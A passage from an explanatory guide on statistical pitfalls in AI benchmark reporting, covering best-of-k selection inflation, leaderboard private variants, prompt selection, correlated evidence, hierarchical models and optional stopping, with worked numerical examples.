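Developers also choose who tests a model early. They may invite people who liked their earlier models, and a tester who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be gentle. Criticism from such a tester is therefore stronger evidence than praise. For example, Every's unenthusiastic verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra deserves more weight than an enthusiastic one would.

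### The best of several equally good variants

Suppose a developer tests k equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each score has a normally distributed chance error with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one error is below x standard deviations. If the errors are independent, all k are below x with probability Φ(x)ᵏ. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the highest error, and its average is:

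aₖ = ∫ x × kφ(x)Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the density of the normal distribution, and the integral runs over all values of x. For two variants, aₖ is 1/√π, or 0.56. It is 1.16 for five variants and 1.54 for ten, so the best of ten scores is on average 1.54σ too high.

The variants may have some luck in common, for instance because they all answered the same questions. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the common part of the error moves every variant equally and so has no influence on which one wins. Only the specific part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², adds to the inflation:

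Inflation = aₖ × σ × √(1 − ρ)

A high ρ thus reduces the inflation from choosing, but the common error remains in the published score.

The inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts. Even the best of 100 equally good variants is only about 2.5σ too high on average, so this kind of selection is unlikely to explain a lead of five standard errors, but it can easily produce a lead of one or two. Selection also makes the usual error bars misleading. A 95% interval should lie entirely above the true score 2.5% of the time, but for the best of ten independent scores the figure is 22%.

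### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some developers could test many variants there privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March.

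To see how much chance alone could affect the results, they submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points, which implies a σ of about 11. The table uses this σ in the formula.

| Equally good variants tested | aₖ | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, ρ = 0.5 |
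|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 12 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 16 points |

Singh and colleagues' simulations gave larger gains than those in the table, probably because the simulated variants differed in quality. The paper is inconsistent about the size of these gains, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another, although testing more variants should not reduce the gain.

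That difference matters because choosing a variant that voters really prefer is an improvement. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 15 points and the noise is still 11. The highest observed score is then 29 points above the average variant, but the variant that got it is truly only 19 points above average, so the published score is 10 points too high. For a given amount of noise, the published score is therefore most inflated when the variants are equally good.

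Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes two ways to define it in experiments that compare treatments. One compares the top estimate with the true value of the best option, and the other compares it with the true value of the option selected. Someone who will use the released variant needs the second definition, which gives 10 points in the example, while the first gives about 5.5.

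The inflation reaches the public leaderboard only if the public score includes votes cast before the developer chose which version to publish. If half the votes are from before that choice, about half the inflation remains. Later votes don't add to it, because their errors could not have influenced the choice. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to customers.

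The researchers disclosed a conflict of interest. Several worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer comparisons than commercial rivals did. The conflict is a reason to check their interpretation, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

### Prompts that happen to work well

A developer can also choose among prompts for a single model. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. They ran each model on 11 tasks, with about 40 reasonable prompts per task, and compared the results with public leaderboard scores. For most models, the reported scores tended to be above the median score across prompts, although several reported scores for one family, BGE, were unusually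 low.

If one developer used its best prompts while the others kept their defaults, the ranking could change. The largest BGE model, for example, rose from fifth to third. If one model had its best prompts and its rivals had their worst, any of the six could come first. This second case is unrealistic on a leaderboard, where developers set only their own prompts, but it could occur in a report whose author sets the prompts for every model.

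Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that this bias need not be intentional. A reported score above the median also does not prove selection, because a developer may have trained its model with the default prompt. The score would then mislead only users who write their own prompts instead of using the default. All six models were far from the frontier, so the study is better evidence that prompts can matter than of how much they matter for a new frontier model.

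Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied software that searches for good prompts, using 11 open-weight models and questions on mathematics and law. After each search, they scored a shortlist of prompts on a separate set of questions. The highest of those scores was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value.

Part of that gap is the best prompt's real advantage over a typical one, rather than inflation, because the reference value is a weighted average over the whole shortlist. The weights are nearly equal. A prompt that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%.

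Another method in the paper allows a better comparison by picking the winning prompt on one part of the questions, scoring it on the rest, and averaging the result over ten random splits. Subtracting that average leaves roughly the inflation from using the same questions both to pick the prompt and to score it.

| Subject and search method | Winner scored on the same questions | Winner scored on other questions | Difference |
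|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 points | +2.25 points | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | 0.93 |

The first two columns of figures are relative to the reference value. DSPy is a program for improving prompts. The inflation is a little under one point in every row. This estimate is probably slightly too high, because a search that sees fewer questions picks a slightly worse prompt. An error this small rarely matters when the gain is large, but it can change which of two nearly equal models ranks first.

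### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath problems, far more than any other model. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that o3 solved about 10% in Epoch AI's own test, published on 18 April 2025, after the model's public release.

The two tests differed in several ways. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's research chief had said the higher score came from "aggressive" test-time settings, meaning the model used a lot of computation on each problem. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have used a stronger harness or a different set of problems, since an earlier edition had 180 problems and Epoch AI's test used 290. ARC Prize, which had tested a version of o3 before release, said the public version was a different model. OpenAI said it had tuned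 the public version for speed.

The change in problems probably can't explain the gap by itself. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all the earlier problems, the same model under the same conditions would have scored at least 45/290, or 15.5%, even if it failed every new one. The rest of the gap would have to come from the harness, the amount of computation, the model version or chance, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

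Both scores may therefore be accurate. The selection effect came from headlining the score obtained under the most favourable conditions. OpenAI did mention the setting, but "25%" is easier to repeat than the conditions behind it. The 10% score was more relevant to someone deciding in April whether to use the public model, while the 25% score was better evidence of what OpenAI could achieve with a large budget.

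A developer can also influence which benchmarks exist. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath's 300 core problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had access to many problems and solutions before the announcement, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. It also reports that Epoch AI kept a separate set private for independent tests.

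### How to read a missing result

To find gaps in a launch table, a reader can compare it with the developer's last release and with rivals' current tables, then check whether the missing score is in the system card. If it isn't, the question is how probable the silence would be if the score were good:

Likelihood ratio of silence = P(silence if the score is bad) / P(silence if the score is good)

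Suppose a model's other results predict a score of 72% on a benchmark, with a standard error of 8 points, and a rival has published 70%. Suppose also that the developer never publishes a score below its rival's. The table shows what a reader should expect the unpublished score to be.

| Share of good scores the developer publishes | Likelihood ratio of silence | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| All | No upper limit | 64% |
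| 80% | 5 | 67% |
| 40% | 1.7 | 70% |

If the developer has reported this benchmark for its last three models, one of the first two rows may be realistic. If it has never reported the benchmark, even the last row may overstate the evidence. In Benchmarking-Cultures-25, even the most popular benchmark appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, so the absence of any one benchmark is usually weak evidence.

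Mistral had not reported a GPQA score for its Large model, so Epoch AI's comparison used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. At 48.6%, it was the lowest of the eight scores. This is consistent with developers leaving out weak results, but the model was also from July 2024 and was compared with models from 2025.

A missing score can have many innocent explanations. The benchmark may be too easy to separate new models, the run may be unfinished, or safety filters may block so many questions that the score would mean little. The benchmark may also be too expensive to run. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a cost of $26,000 for running GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

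The developer may also have lost confidence in the benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. A reader can test this explanation by checking whether the developer drops other faulty benchmarks too. Many developers keep reporting results on faulty benchmarks. In July 2025, a review found that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the mentions of the test in 2025 announcements came after the review.

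Several missing scores in one table are not independent evidence. If a developer publishes three benchmark scores instead of twelve, a decision to keep the announcement short may explain all nine omissions. Missing scores are more suspicious when the developer has kept the rest of its earlier table and dropped only the benchmarks on which a rival leads.

### Remedies and what they cost

**A suite fixed in advance** prevents the developer from choosing benchmarks after seeing the scores. GardenBench, for example, runs about 100 short tests on leading models every day and publishes the results. A full run costs less than $50, but larger suites are much more expensive. One run of the Holistic Agentic Leaderboard, with nine models and nine benchmarks, cost $40,000.

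A cheap suite has to consist mostly of short tasks, so it can't replace tests of week-long projects. Developers can also train for a suite they know in advance. Frequent testing also lets someone choose to quote a model's best day. In two weeks of GardenBench results, the top three models often changed places. Someone who checks results repeatedly as they accumulate can also choose when to stop testing, which needs a separate correction.

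**Reports of every run** let readers see the full set of results a score came from. Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing all leaderboard results, including those of private variants, and limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. This could discourage useful testing, since developers would have to reveal failed experiments and unreleased models. A long list of early runs would also include many that failed because of software bugs. A less burdensome compromise is for developers to state how many variants and prompts they tried, which gives the reader a value for k.

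Standard reporting forms offer limited help with selection. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) proposes a short form that lists each benchmark with its score, metric and prompting method. It does not require expensive new tests, which limits the burden on developers. The form would make missing details obvious. In the example for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, several scores have no metric listed. But the form has no field for results that the developer obtained and left out, so a complete card can still be selective.

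**Using separate questions for choosing and scoring** removes the inflation that comes from picking a prompt or variant by its score, but it makes the result less precise. If a tester uses half of a benchmark to choose and half to score, the standard error is about 1.4 times as large as it would be with all the questions. Averaging over many splits recovers some of the lost precision.

**Shrinking a top score towards the expected one** is something a reader can do without the developer's help. Let m be the score that the reader expected before seeing the result, τ the standard deviation of true scores around m, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Then:

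Adjusted score = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (published score − m)

Suppose a reader expects a leaderboard score of 1,250, with a τ of 15 points, and the model scores 1,290 with a σ of 11. The factor in brackets is 225/346, or 0.65, so the adjusted score is 1,276. After many more votes, σ might fall to 4, and a score of 1,290 would then be adjusted to 1,287.

This adjustment already accounts for the selection of the best variant, provided that m and τ describe the variants before anyone selected one. Subtracting the best-of-k inflation as well would correct for that selection twice. If m comes from the developer's earlier published scores, it may be too high, because those scores could also have been the best of several.

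Shrinking underrates real breakthroughs at first. In the example, a model whose true score is 1,290 would get about 1,276 until more votes arrived. A reader who would lose more by missing a dangerous capability than by raising a false alarm may therefore prefer to act on the unadjusted score while waiting for a second test.

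## Combine the results into one estimate

After correcting the early results for selection and for any bias of known direction, a reader can combine them with an expectation based on earlier releases. The methods range from a simple discount to a full statistical model. All of them require an estimate of the error that the results share, which can't be obtained from the results alone.

Suppose a reader wants to estimate how many points better a new model is than its predecessor. Earlier releases suggest a gain of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 4. Five early results, already converted to one scale, show an average gain of 8. Each result has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3. All five also share a bias with a standard deviation of 2, which is equally likely to raise or lower them. From here on, the figure after a ± sign is one standard deviation.

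If all the errors follow normal distributions, the best estimate weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. A reader who treats the five results as independent and overlooks the shared bias would calculate:

Precision of the prior: 1/4² = 0.0625
Precision of the five results: 1/(3²/5) = 0.556
Estimate = (0.0625 × 3 + 0.556 × 8) / 0.618 = 7.5
Standard deviation = 1/√0.618 = 1.3

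Averaging reduces the five separate errors but leaves the shared bias as it was, so the right calculation is:

Variance of the average: 2² + 3²/5 = 5.8
Precision of the five results: 1/5.8 = 0.172
Estimate = (0.0625 × 3 + 0.172 × 8) / 0.235 = 6.7
Standard deviation = 1/√0.235 = 2.1

The estimate falls by less than a point, but the chance that the true gain is below 5 points rises from 2.5% to 21%. A single result has a variance of 2² + 3² = 13, so the effective sample size is 13/5.8, or 2.2.

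The same sum shows which further results would be worth having.

| Evidence | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|
| The five results | 2.1 |
| Twenty more of the same kind | 1.9 |
| An unlimited number of the same kind | 1.8 |
| The five, plus one result free of the shared bias | 1.7 |

The single result in the last row has an error of its own of 3 points, like the others, and raises the precision by 1/9, to 0.346. Twenty more results like the others only reduce the variance of the average from 5.8 to 4.36. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found more generally that when sources are dependent, the value of each additional one can fall rapidly, and even an unlimited number can provide much less than perfect information.

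### Scale the likelihood ratio

The simplest method suits a yes-or-no question. It is the discount that earlier turned ten likelihood ratios of 3 into a combined ratio of about 19, written here for ratios of any size:

Log of combined ratio = (n_eff / n) × sum of the separate logs

Suppose you want to know whether the gain is about 7 points, enough to justify switching models, or only about 2.5. In the example, a result of 8 is about three times as probable if the gain is 7 as if it is 2.5. If the five results were independent, their ratios would multiply to 3⁵, or 243. After the discount, the combined ratio is 3²·²⁴, or about 12. A reader who began with odds of 1 to 4 in favor of the larger gain should now give it a probability of 75%. Without the discount, the probability would be 98%.

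Each separate ratio also has to allow for the shared bias. If the reader calculates a ratio using only the result's own error of 3 points, the ratio is about 5 instead of 3, and the discounted product is 38, about three times too high.

This shortcut is exact if the errors are normal, with equal variances and equal correlations between every pair. It can be badly wrong for clean red-team reports. In the earlier case of ten teams with one list of attacks, the list had a 10% chance of missing the fault altogether. The correlation between two teams' misses is 0.29, which makes n_eff 2.8 and the discounted ratio 0.03, while the true ratio is 0.10. Jacobs (1995) notes in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* that a group of dependent experts is worth some smaller number of independent ones, but that in some cases only upper and lower limits on that number are available.

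### Weight each result by its covariances

When some results share more than others, a single ρ is too crude. The reader can instead write down a covariance matrix, Σ, with each result's error variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. In the example, that is 13 on the diagonal and 4 everywhere else. The weights that give the most precise average are:

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

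Here **1** is a column of ones, and the variance of the weighted average is 1/(**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**). For the five results, every weight is one fifth and the variance is 5.8, as before.

*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) presents a model for combining dependent forecasts from experts, statistical models or other sources. The calculation is manageable when the errors are normally distributed, but Winkler found that the result is quite sensitive to how dependent the forecasts are.

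One new model's results are too few to estimate a full covariance matrix, which for 25 results has 325 separate variances and covariances. The practical way is to build the matrix from the table of what the results share, by giving each shared cause a variance. The covariance of two results is then the sum of the variances of the causes they share.

Suppose three of the five results also share an AI grader, whose bias has a standard deviation of 2. Those three each get 13% of the weight, and the other two get 30% each. The weighted average is typically off by 2.60 points, and a plain average of the five by 2.69, so weighting reduces the typical error by only 0.09 points. Leaving the grader's bias out of the uncertainty would be a larger mistake than using the plain average. Clemen (1989), a review of research on combining forecasts, similarly found that simple combinations often do reasonably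 well compared with more complex ones.

Weights can also turn negative. Let σ₁² and σ₂² be the error variances of two results and c their covariance. Then:

Weight of result 2 = (σ₁² − c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c)

This is below zero whenever c is larger than σ₁². Treat the average of the original five results as result 1, with a variance of 5.8. Result 2 comes from a sixth test that is twice as sensitive to the shared bias, perhaps because the faulty part of the harness affects twice as many of its tasks. Its variance is 4² + 3² = 25, and its covariance with the average is 2 × 4 = 8. Its weight is:

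(5.8 − 8) / (5.8 + 25 − 16) = −0.15

If the sixth test shows a gain of 12 points, the final estimate falls from 6.7 to 6.3. The higher score lowers the estimate because the sixth test is the most prone to bias, and a larger gain there than on the other tests suggests that bias is inflating all of the results.

The logic is sound, but the estimate depends on how sensitive the sixth test is, which the reader has probably guessed. If it were only as sensitive as the others, the same score of 12 would raise the estimate to 7.2. Unless someone has measured the difference in sensitivity, it is safer to set a negative weight to zero.

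### Fit a model with a term for each shared cause

A hierarchical Bayesian model describes how the results arose, level by level, and estimates all the unknown quantities together. For the example, it has three lines:

θ ~ Normal(3, 4)
b ~ Normal(0, 2)
xᵢ ~ Normal(θ + b, 3)

The second number in each bracket is a standard deviation. The results average 5 points above the prior's 3, and the model divides this surprise in proportion to the variances of its possible causes:

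Real gain: 5 × 16/21.8 = 3.7 points
Shared bias: 5 × 4/21.8 = 0.9 points
Average of the separate errors: 5 × 1.8/21.8 = 0.4 points

Adding 3.7 to the prior's 3 gives the same 6.7 as before. The full model can also handle pass/fail data, unequal numbers of questions and several overlapping causes.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework of this kind for the UK's AISI. It treats repeated attempts as nested within questions, questions within subject areas, and so on up to the model. Through what statisticians call partial pooling, estimates at each level also draw on information from the levels above, so a score based on little data moves towards the average of its group.

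In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over all the questions is 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the two subject scores, at roughly two thirds, with an interval that spans both. For someone whose own work is mostly reasoning questions, though, the plain average might be closer to what they want to estimate.

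Luettgau and colleagues also report that their intervals are much wider than the usual standard errors. For the two subjects, the intervals look wider only because they are 95% intervals being compared with single standard errors. An ordinary 95% interval for that many questions would run from 44% to 50% for coding and from 83% to 85% for reasoning, almost exactly matching their model's intervals. Their model's benefit is in the overall figure.

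*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, summarises guidance the agency published in February 2026. Like Miller, it separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and it recommends stating which of the two a score estimates. NIST tested mixed models, which are closely related to AISI's framework, on data from 22 language models and three benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower intervals than simpler methods for accuracy on the wider population. They need more assumptions, but the evaluator can check some of them against the data.

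Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group test prompts by the similarity of their text and add those groups to a hierarchical model. This reduced the average error by 4% to 73% on benchmarks of resistance to attack. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a framework that assesses the AI graders while answering the main research question.

The example models in *HiBayES* have terms for subject, task and reasoning effort, but none has a term for an error common to every result. A reader who wants to account for such a bias has to add a term for it and decide how large the bias is likely to be. In the five-result example, the results reduce the standard deviation of the bias only from 2 to 1.8, and even that reduction depends on the prior for the gain. The usual checks that the software ran properly would not reveal that this term is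 missing.

Every such model also needs priors for how much its groups differ. Luettgau and colleagues argue that stating a prior openly lets other researchers criticise it, and their coding and reasoning example shows why this is useful. They call its prior for the spread between subjects mildly informative, but it implies typical differences of only a few percentage points, and the two subjects differ by 37 points. With thousands of questions, the data outweigh the prior for the two subjects tested. But two subjects are too few to estimate the spread well, so a prediction for a third would be too confident.

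AISI's software, *HiBayES*, works on logs from Inspect, the institute's own testing software, which limits who can use it. Readers who have only published scores can still use the three-line model above, which needs only a calculator.

Some people prefer not to use a prior. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces a frequentist toolkit, although it acknowledges that one of its own recommendations for intervals is evidence for Bayesian methods. Without a prior, the example's estimate is 8 ± 2.4. That margin still has to include the shared bias; leaving it out would give 8 ± 1.3.

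### Give a range of answers

If the size of the shared bias is very uncertain, the reader can repeat the calculation for several values and report all the answers. Each result's own error is 3 points throughout the table.

| Standard deviation of the shared bias | Error correlation ρ | n_eff | Estimated gain | Chance that the gain exceeds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 97% |
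| 1 | 0.10 | 3.6 | 7.3 ± 1.5 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 2.2 | 6.7 ± 2.1 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 6.0 ± 2.5 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.4 | 5.4 ± 2.9 | 55% |

In every row, a gain above 5 points is more likely than not, so a company that needs only that much confidence can switch models. A company that needs to be 90% sure should switch only if the shared bias is below about 1.2 points, so a better estimate of the bias would be worth paying for.

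Because the range has no probabilities attached, people can quote whichever end of the table suits their view of the new model. One remedy is to average over the rows. If the reader thinks that 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely sizes for the bias, the combined estimate is 6.6 ± 2.2, almost the same as using 2 alone. Uncertainty about the bias therefore has little effect on a central estimate, but it can change the conclusion when the reader needs to be very confident.

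Readers who can't set a limit on how dependent the results are may prefer e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid when averaged under any dependence.

### Where the figure for shared bias comes from

**Past gaps between early and later results** are the most direct source. Suppose that for six earlier releases, the average of five early results exceeded a later, unbiased result by 5, −2, 4, 1, −5 and 4 points. The average of the squared gaps is 87/6, or 14.5. Part of that comes from the separate errors, which contribute 1.8 for the early average and 9 for the later result:

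Shared bias = √(14.5 − 1.8 − 9) = 1.9 points

Six gaps give only a rough answer, since the 95% interval runs from zero to nearly 8 points. The gaps should also be calculated for the quantity being estimated, which here is the gain over the previous model. If the later results used the same harness as the early ones, comparing them won't reveal the harness's bias.

The bias also depends on the kind of test. Developers' past scores on GPQA Diamond were close to Epoch AI's, but those small gaps are a poor guide to the bias on ARC-AGI-3, where the harness makes a large difference to the score.

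**One-factor checks** replace part of the guess with a measurement. Suppose the reader attributes 3 of the shared variance of 4 to an AI grader and 1 to everything else. People regrade a sample of both models' answers and find that the grader inflated the gain by 1 point, with a standard error of 0.8. If the reader takes the check at face value, the corrected results average 7, the shared variance falls to 1 + 0.8² = 1.64, and the estimate becomes 6.3 ± 1.7. The check reduces the uncertainty as much as a new result without the shared bias would have.

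Without records or checks, the correlation has to come from **stated judgement**. People find it hard to name a correlation directly, so it may help to ask them, "If one of these results turned out to be 4 points too high, how much too high would the next one probably be?" An answer of 1.2 points implies a ρ of 0.3. With a total variance of 13, this gives a shared bias of √(0.3 × 13), or 2.0 points.

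*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared ways of asking people for correlations. Direct estimates varied less than those derived from other questions. Experience with the quantities and training in the method each helped somewhat. Averaging one person's answers from several methods could also improve accuracy, so a reader might use both the direct question and the concrete one and average the resulting estimates.

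### The objection that this is guesswork

The judged bias of 2 points is a guess, but using the published errors alone doesn't avoid guessing. It amounts to setting the bias to exactly zero, which is usually less plausible. The table compares how much harm each guess does if it is wrong, assuming that the true standard deviation of the shared bias is 2 and that everything else in the example is right.

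| Bias the reader assumes | Typical error the reader expects | Actual typical error | How often a 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 74% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 84% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 95% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 98% |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 98% |

The estimate is about equally good in the first four rows. But assuming a value of zero makes the intervals too narrow, so one in four misses the truth instead of one in twenty. Guessing half the true value removes nearly half of those excess misses.

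Overestimating the shared bias also makes the estimate less accurate. In the last row, the reader stays so close to the prior that the estimate is worse than if they had ignored the bias. If there were no shared bias, assuming 2 points would raise the typical error from 1.3 to 1.5.

The objection is partly right, because someone who picks the figure after seeing the scores can pick one that produces the answer they want. Writing down the figure and the reasons for it beforehand largely prevents this.

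### What people do without a calculation

Experiments suggest that many people would give the overconfident answer unaided. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants, mostly students, for accurate estimates of a hidden number. Four computers each produced an unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw the first computer's estimate and the average of that estimate with each of the other three.

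In one round, the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, and the best answer for both was 7.75. Simply averaging the second group's numbers gives 9.88, because the first computer's 12 is counted several times. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for fully correcting for the overlap, to 1, for ignoring it. According to their online appendix, the median score in the main experiment was 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 without them. Most people scored close to 0 or 1. Tripling the payments made participants take longer but did not improve their answers.

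Participants mostly had trouble noticing the problem, not doing the arithmetic. The error disappeared with only two computers and two messages, but came back when participants got more messages, even though these required no extra mathematics. It shrank considerably when the instructions showed the overlapping and separate arrangements side by side. A reader can apply this by first averaging all the results that share a cause into one line, such as "8 ± 2.4" for the five in the example, since listing five separate scores makes the mistake more likely.

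Experience may not teach people to account for overlap. The hidden number in that round was 10, so the people who ignored the overlap happened to be closer. In a separate market experiment, traders saw the true value after every round and still learned little. Statistical training doesn't always prevent the mistake either. *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019) quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman admitting that his updated forecast of the 2016 US election had ignored the correlation between early-voting tallies.

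People may be more likely to make this mistake when they like the conclusion. In *Motivated Mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2022) gave people signals about their own IQ test results that might be repeats. Participants were too slow to suspect that identical signals had one source, especially when the news was good. Someone who hopes a new model is excellent might similarly be slow to ask whether five favourable scores came from one harness.

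These experiments do not show that everyone ignores correlation. Enke and Zimmermann cite studies whose results fit the pattern less well. In *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments*, participants weighed correlated evidence almost correctly, as if they slightly underestimated the correlation.

People can also discount correlated results too much. Hossain and Okui gave participants ten forecasts of a company's earnings, some independent and some with a common error, and explained exactly how the forecasts arose. With five of each kind and a strong common error, the correct total weight on the correlated forecasts was 28%, whereas treating them as independent would have given them 65%. Participants gave too much weight to strongly correlated forecasts and too little to weakly correlated ones.

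Hossain and Okui explain both errors with one model, in which people almost completely ignore correlation and overrate the precision of single forecasts, which leads them to underrate the benefit of averaging. In a second stage, participants saw the average prediction of everyone in the session. Each person had received separate forecasts, so the best choice was to adopt that average, but participants still gave their own prediction 19% to 26% of the weight.

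In the five-result example, a reader who counts all five as a single result because they came from one harness gets 5.8 ± 2.7, or a 61% chance of a gain above 5 points. A reader who ignores them stays at 3 ± 4, or a 31% chance, compared with 79% for the full calculation. A less obvious way to discount the results too much is to count the shared bias twice, for example by adding it to a published margin of error that already allows for differences between harnesses.

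## Update as further results arrive and decide when to act

An estimate made in the first week needs revising as leaderboards add results and slower outside tests are published. The risk of acting on a score that is high by chance grows each time the reader checks whether the evidence is strong enough. The reader also needs a threshold for acting, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

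### Five looks at one comparison

Suppose a tester compares two equally good models on a growing set of questions. The tester checks at five evenly spaced points whether the difference is significant at the 5% level, and announces a winner the first time it is significant. The tester would wrongly announce a winner about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a single check.

If each check used separate data, the figure would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The actual figure is lower because each check reuses the earlier questions, so the five results are strongly correlated. The table gives the standard figures for equally spaced looks at normally distributed data.

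| Looks | False alarms, accumulating data | False alarms if every look used separate data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, got almost the same result by simulation. When there was no true difference between two groups, checking the data 100 times against an unadjusted 5% threshold gave false positives in 37.6% of studies.

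Leaderboards create more chances for error because they rank many models at once. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the results 200 times along the way. Standard methods for putting error bars on ranks produced at least one false conclusion in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test used. With a single planned check, the same methods produced false conclusions in less than 4% of runs, so the repeated checks caused the excess.

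A reader can make this mistake without running any tests. Someone who checks a public leaderboard every morning and switches models on the first day the new one's lead exceeds its margin of error is following the same rule as the tester.

### Trials that stop at a high point

Medical researchers sometimes end a trial early because the treatment already looks clearly better. Stopping rules tend to end a trial at a random high, so the reported benefit is too large on average, according to *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, the protocol for a study of such trials. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared trials that stopped early with pooled results from trials of the same question that did not. A later protocol, *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*,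 puts the average overestimate of relative benefit at about 30%.

One objection is that this comparison is unfair to the stopped trials. If trials stop after a lucky first half, only those without one run to completion, and their results are too low on average. To see how large this effect can be, suppose a treatment's true benefit is 3 points. The standard error is 1 point for a full trial and 1.4 points for half a trial, and the researchers stop halfway if the measured benefit exceeds 4 points.

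| Trials | Share of trials | Average reported benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped halfway | 24% | 4.8 points |
| Completed | 76% | 2.7 points |
| All, weighted by size | 100% | 3.0 points |

The stopped trials overstate the benefit by 61%, but comparing them with the completed ones makes the overstatement look like 78%. So the objection is right that the comparison exaggerates the overstatement, but most of the overstatement is real. In the real data, the amount of exaggeration depends on how many of the comparison trials had a rule that could have stopped them.

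Liu and Garrison (2022, *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*) avoided the problem by simulating a million trials and comparing the estimates from those that stopped early with the true benefit used to generate the data. Bassler, Montori and colleagues (2013, *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit*) reviewed the controversy and maintained that trials stopped early overestimate benefit on average, possibly by a lot when they recorded few events.

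The last row of the table is the useful one for readers of AI evaluations. A result that someone announced because it looked good is too high on its own, but leaving it out makes the average of the rest too low. Pooling all the results, weighted by size, gives the right answer as long as the unexciting ones are published too.

### Evidence as winnings

Some statistical methods stay valid no matter how often evaluators check the results or when they stop. Many of these methods use e-values, which Vovk and Wang (2019) describe in *E-values* as the results of bets against a hypothesis. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that a new model is no better than the old one. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to profit if the hypothesis is true. The e-value is the gambler's wealth, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis.

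Khosravi and Huo use bets of this kind. For each question, the gambler stakes a fixed fraction of the current wealth on the new model outscoring the old one. With a stake of 25%, the wealth changes as follows:

Only the new model is right: wealth × 1.25
Only the old model is right: wealth × 0.75
Both right or both wrong: no change

Suppose the models have disagreed on 40 questions and the new one was right on 28 of them. The wealth is then 1.25²⁸ × 0.75¹², or $16.40. (The full method averages five gamblers with different stakes, because the best stake depends on the unknown gap between the models.)

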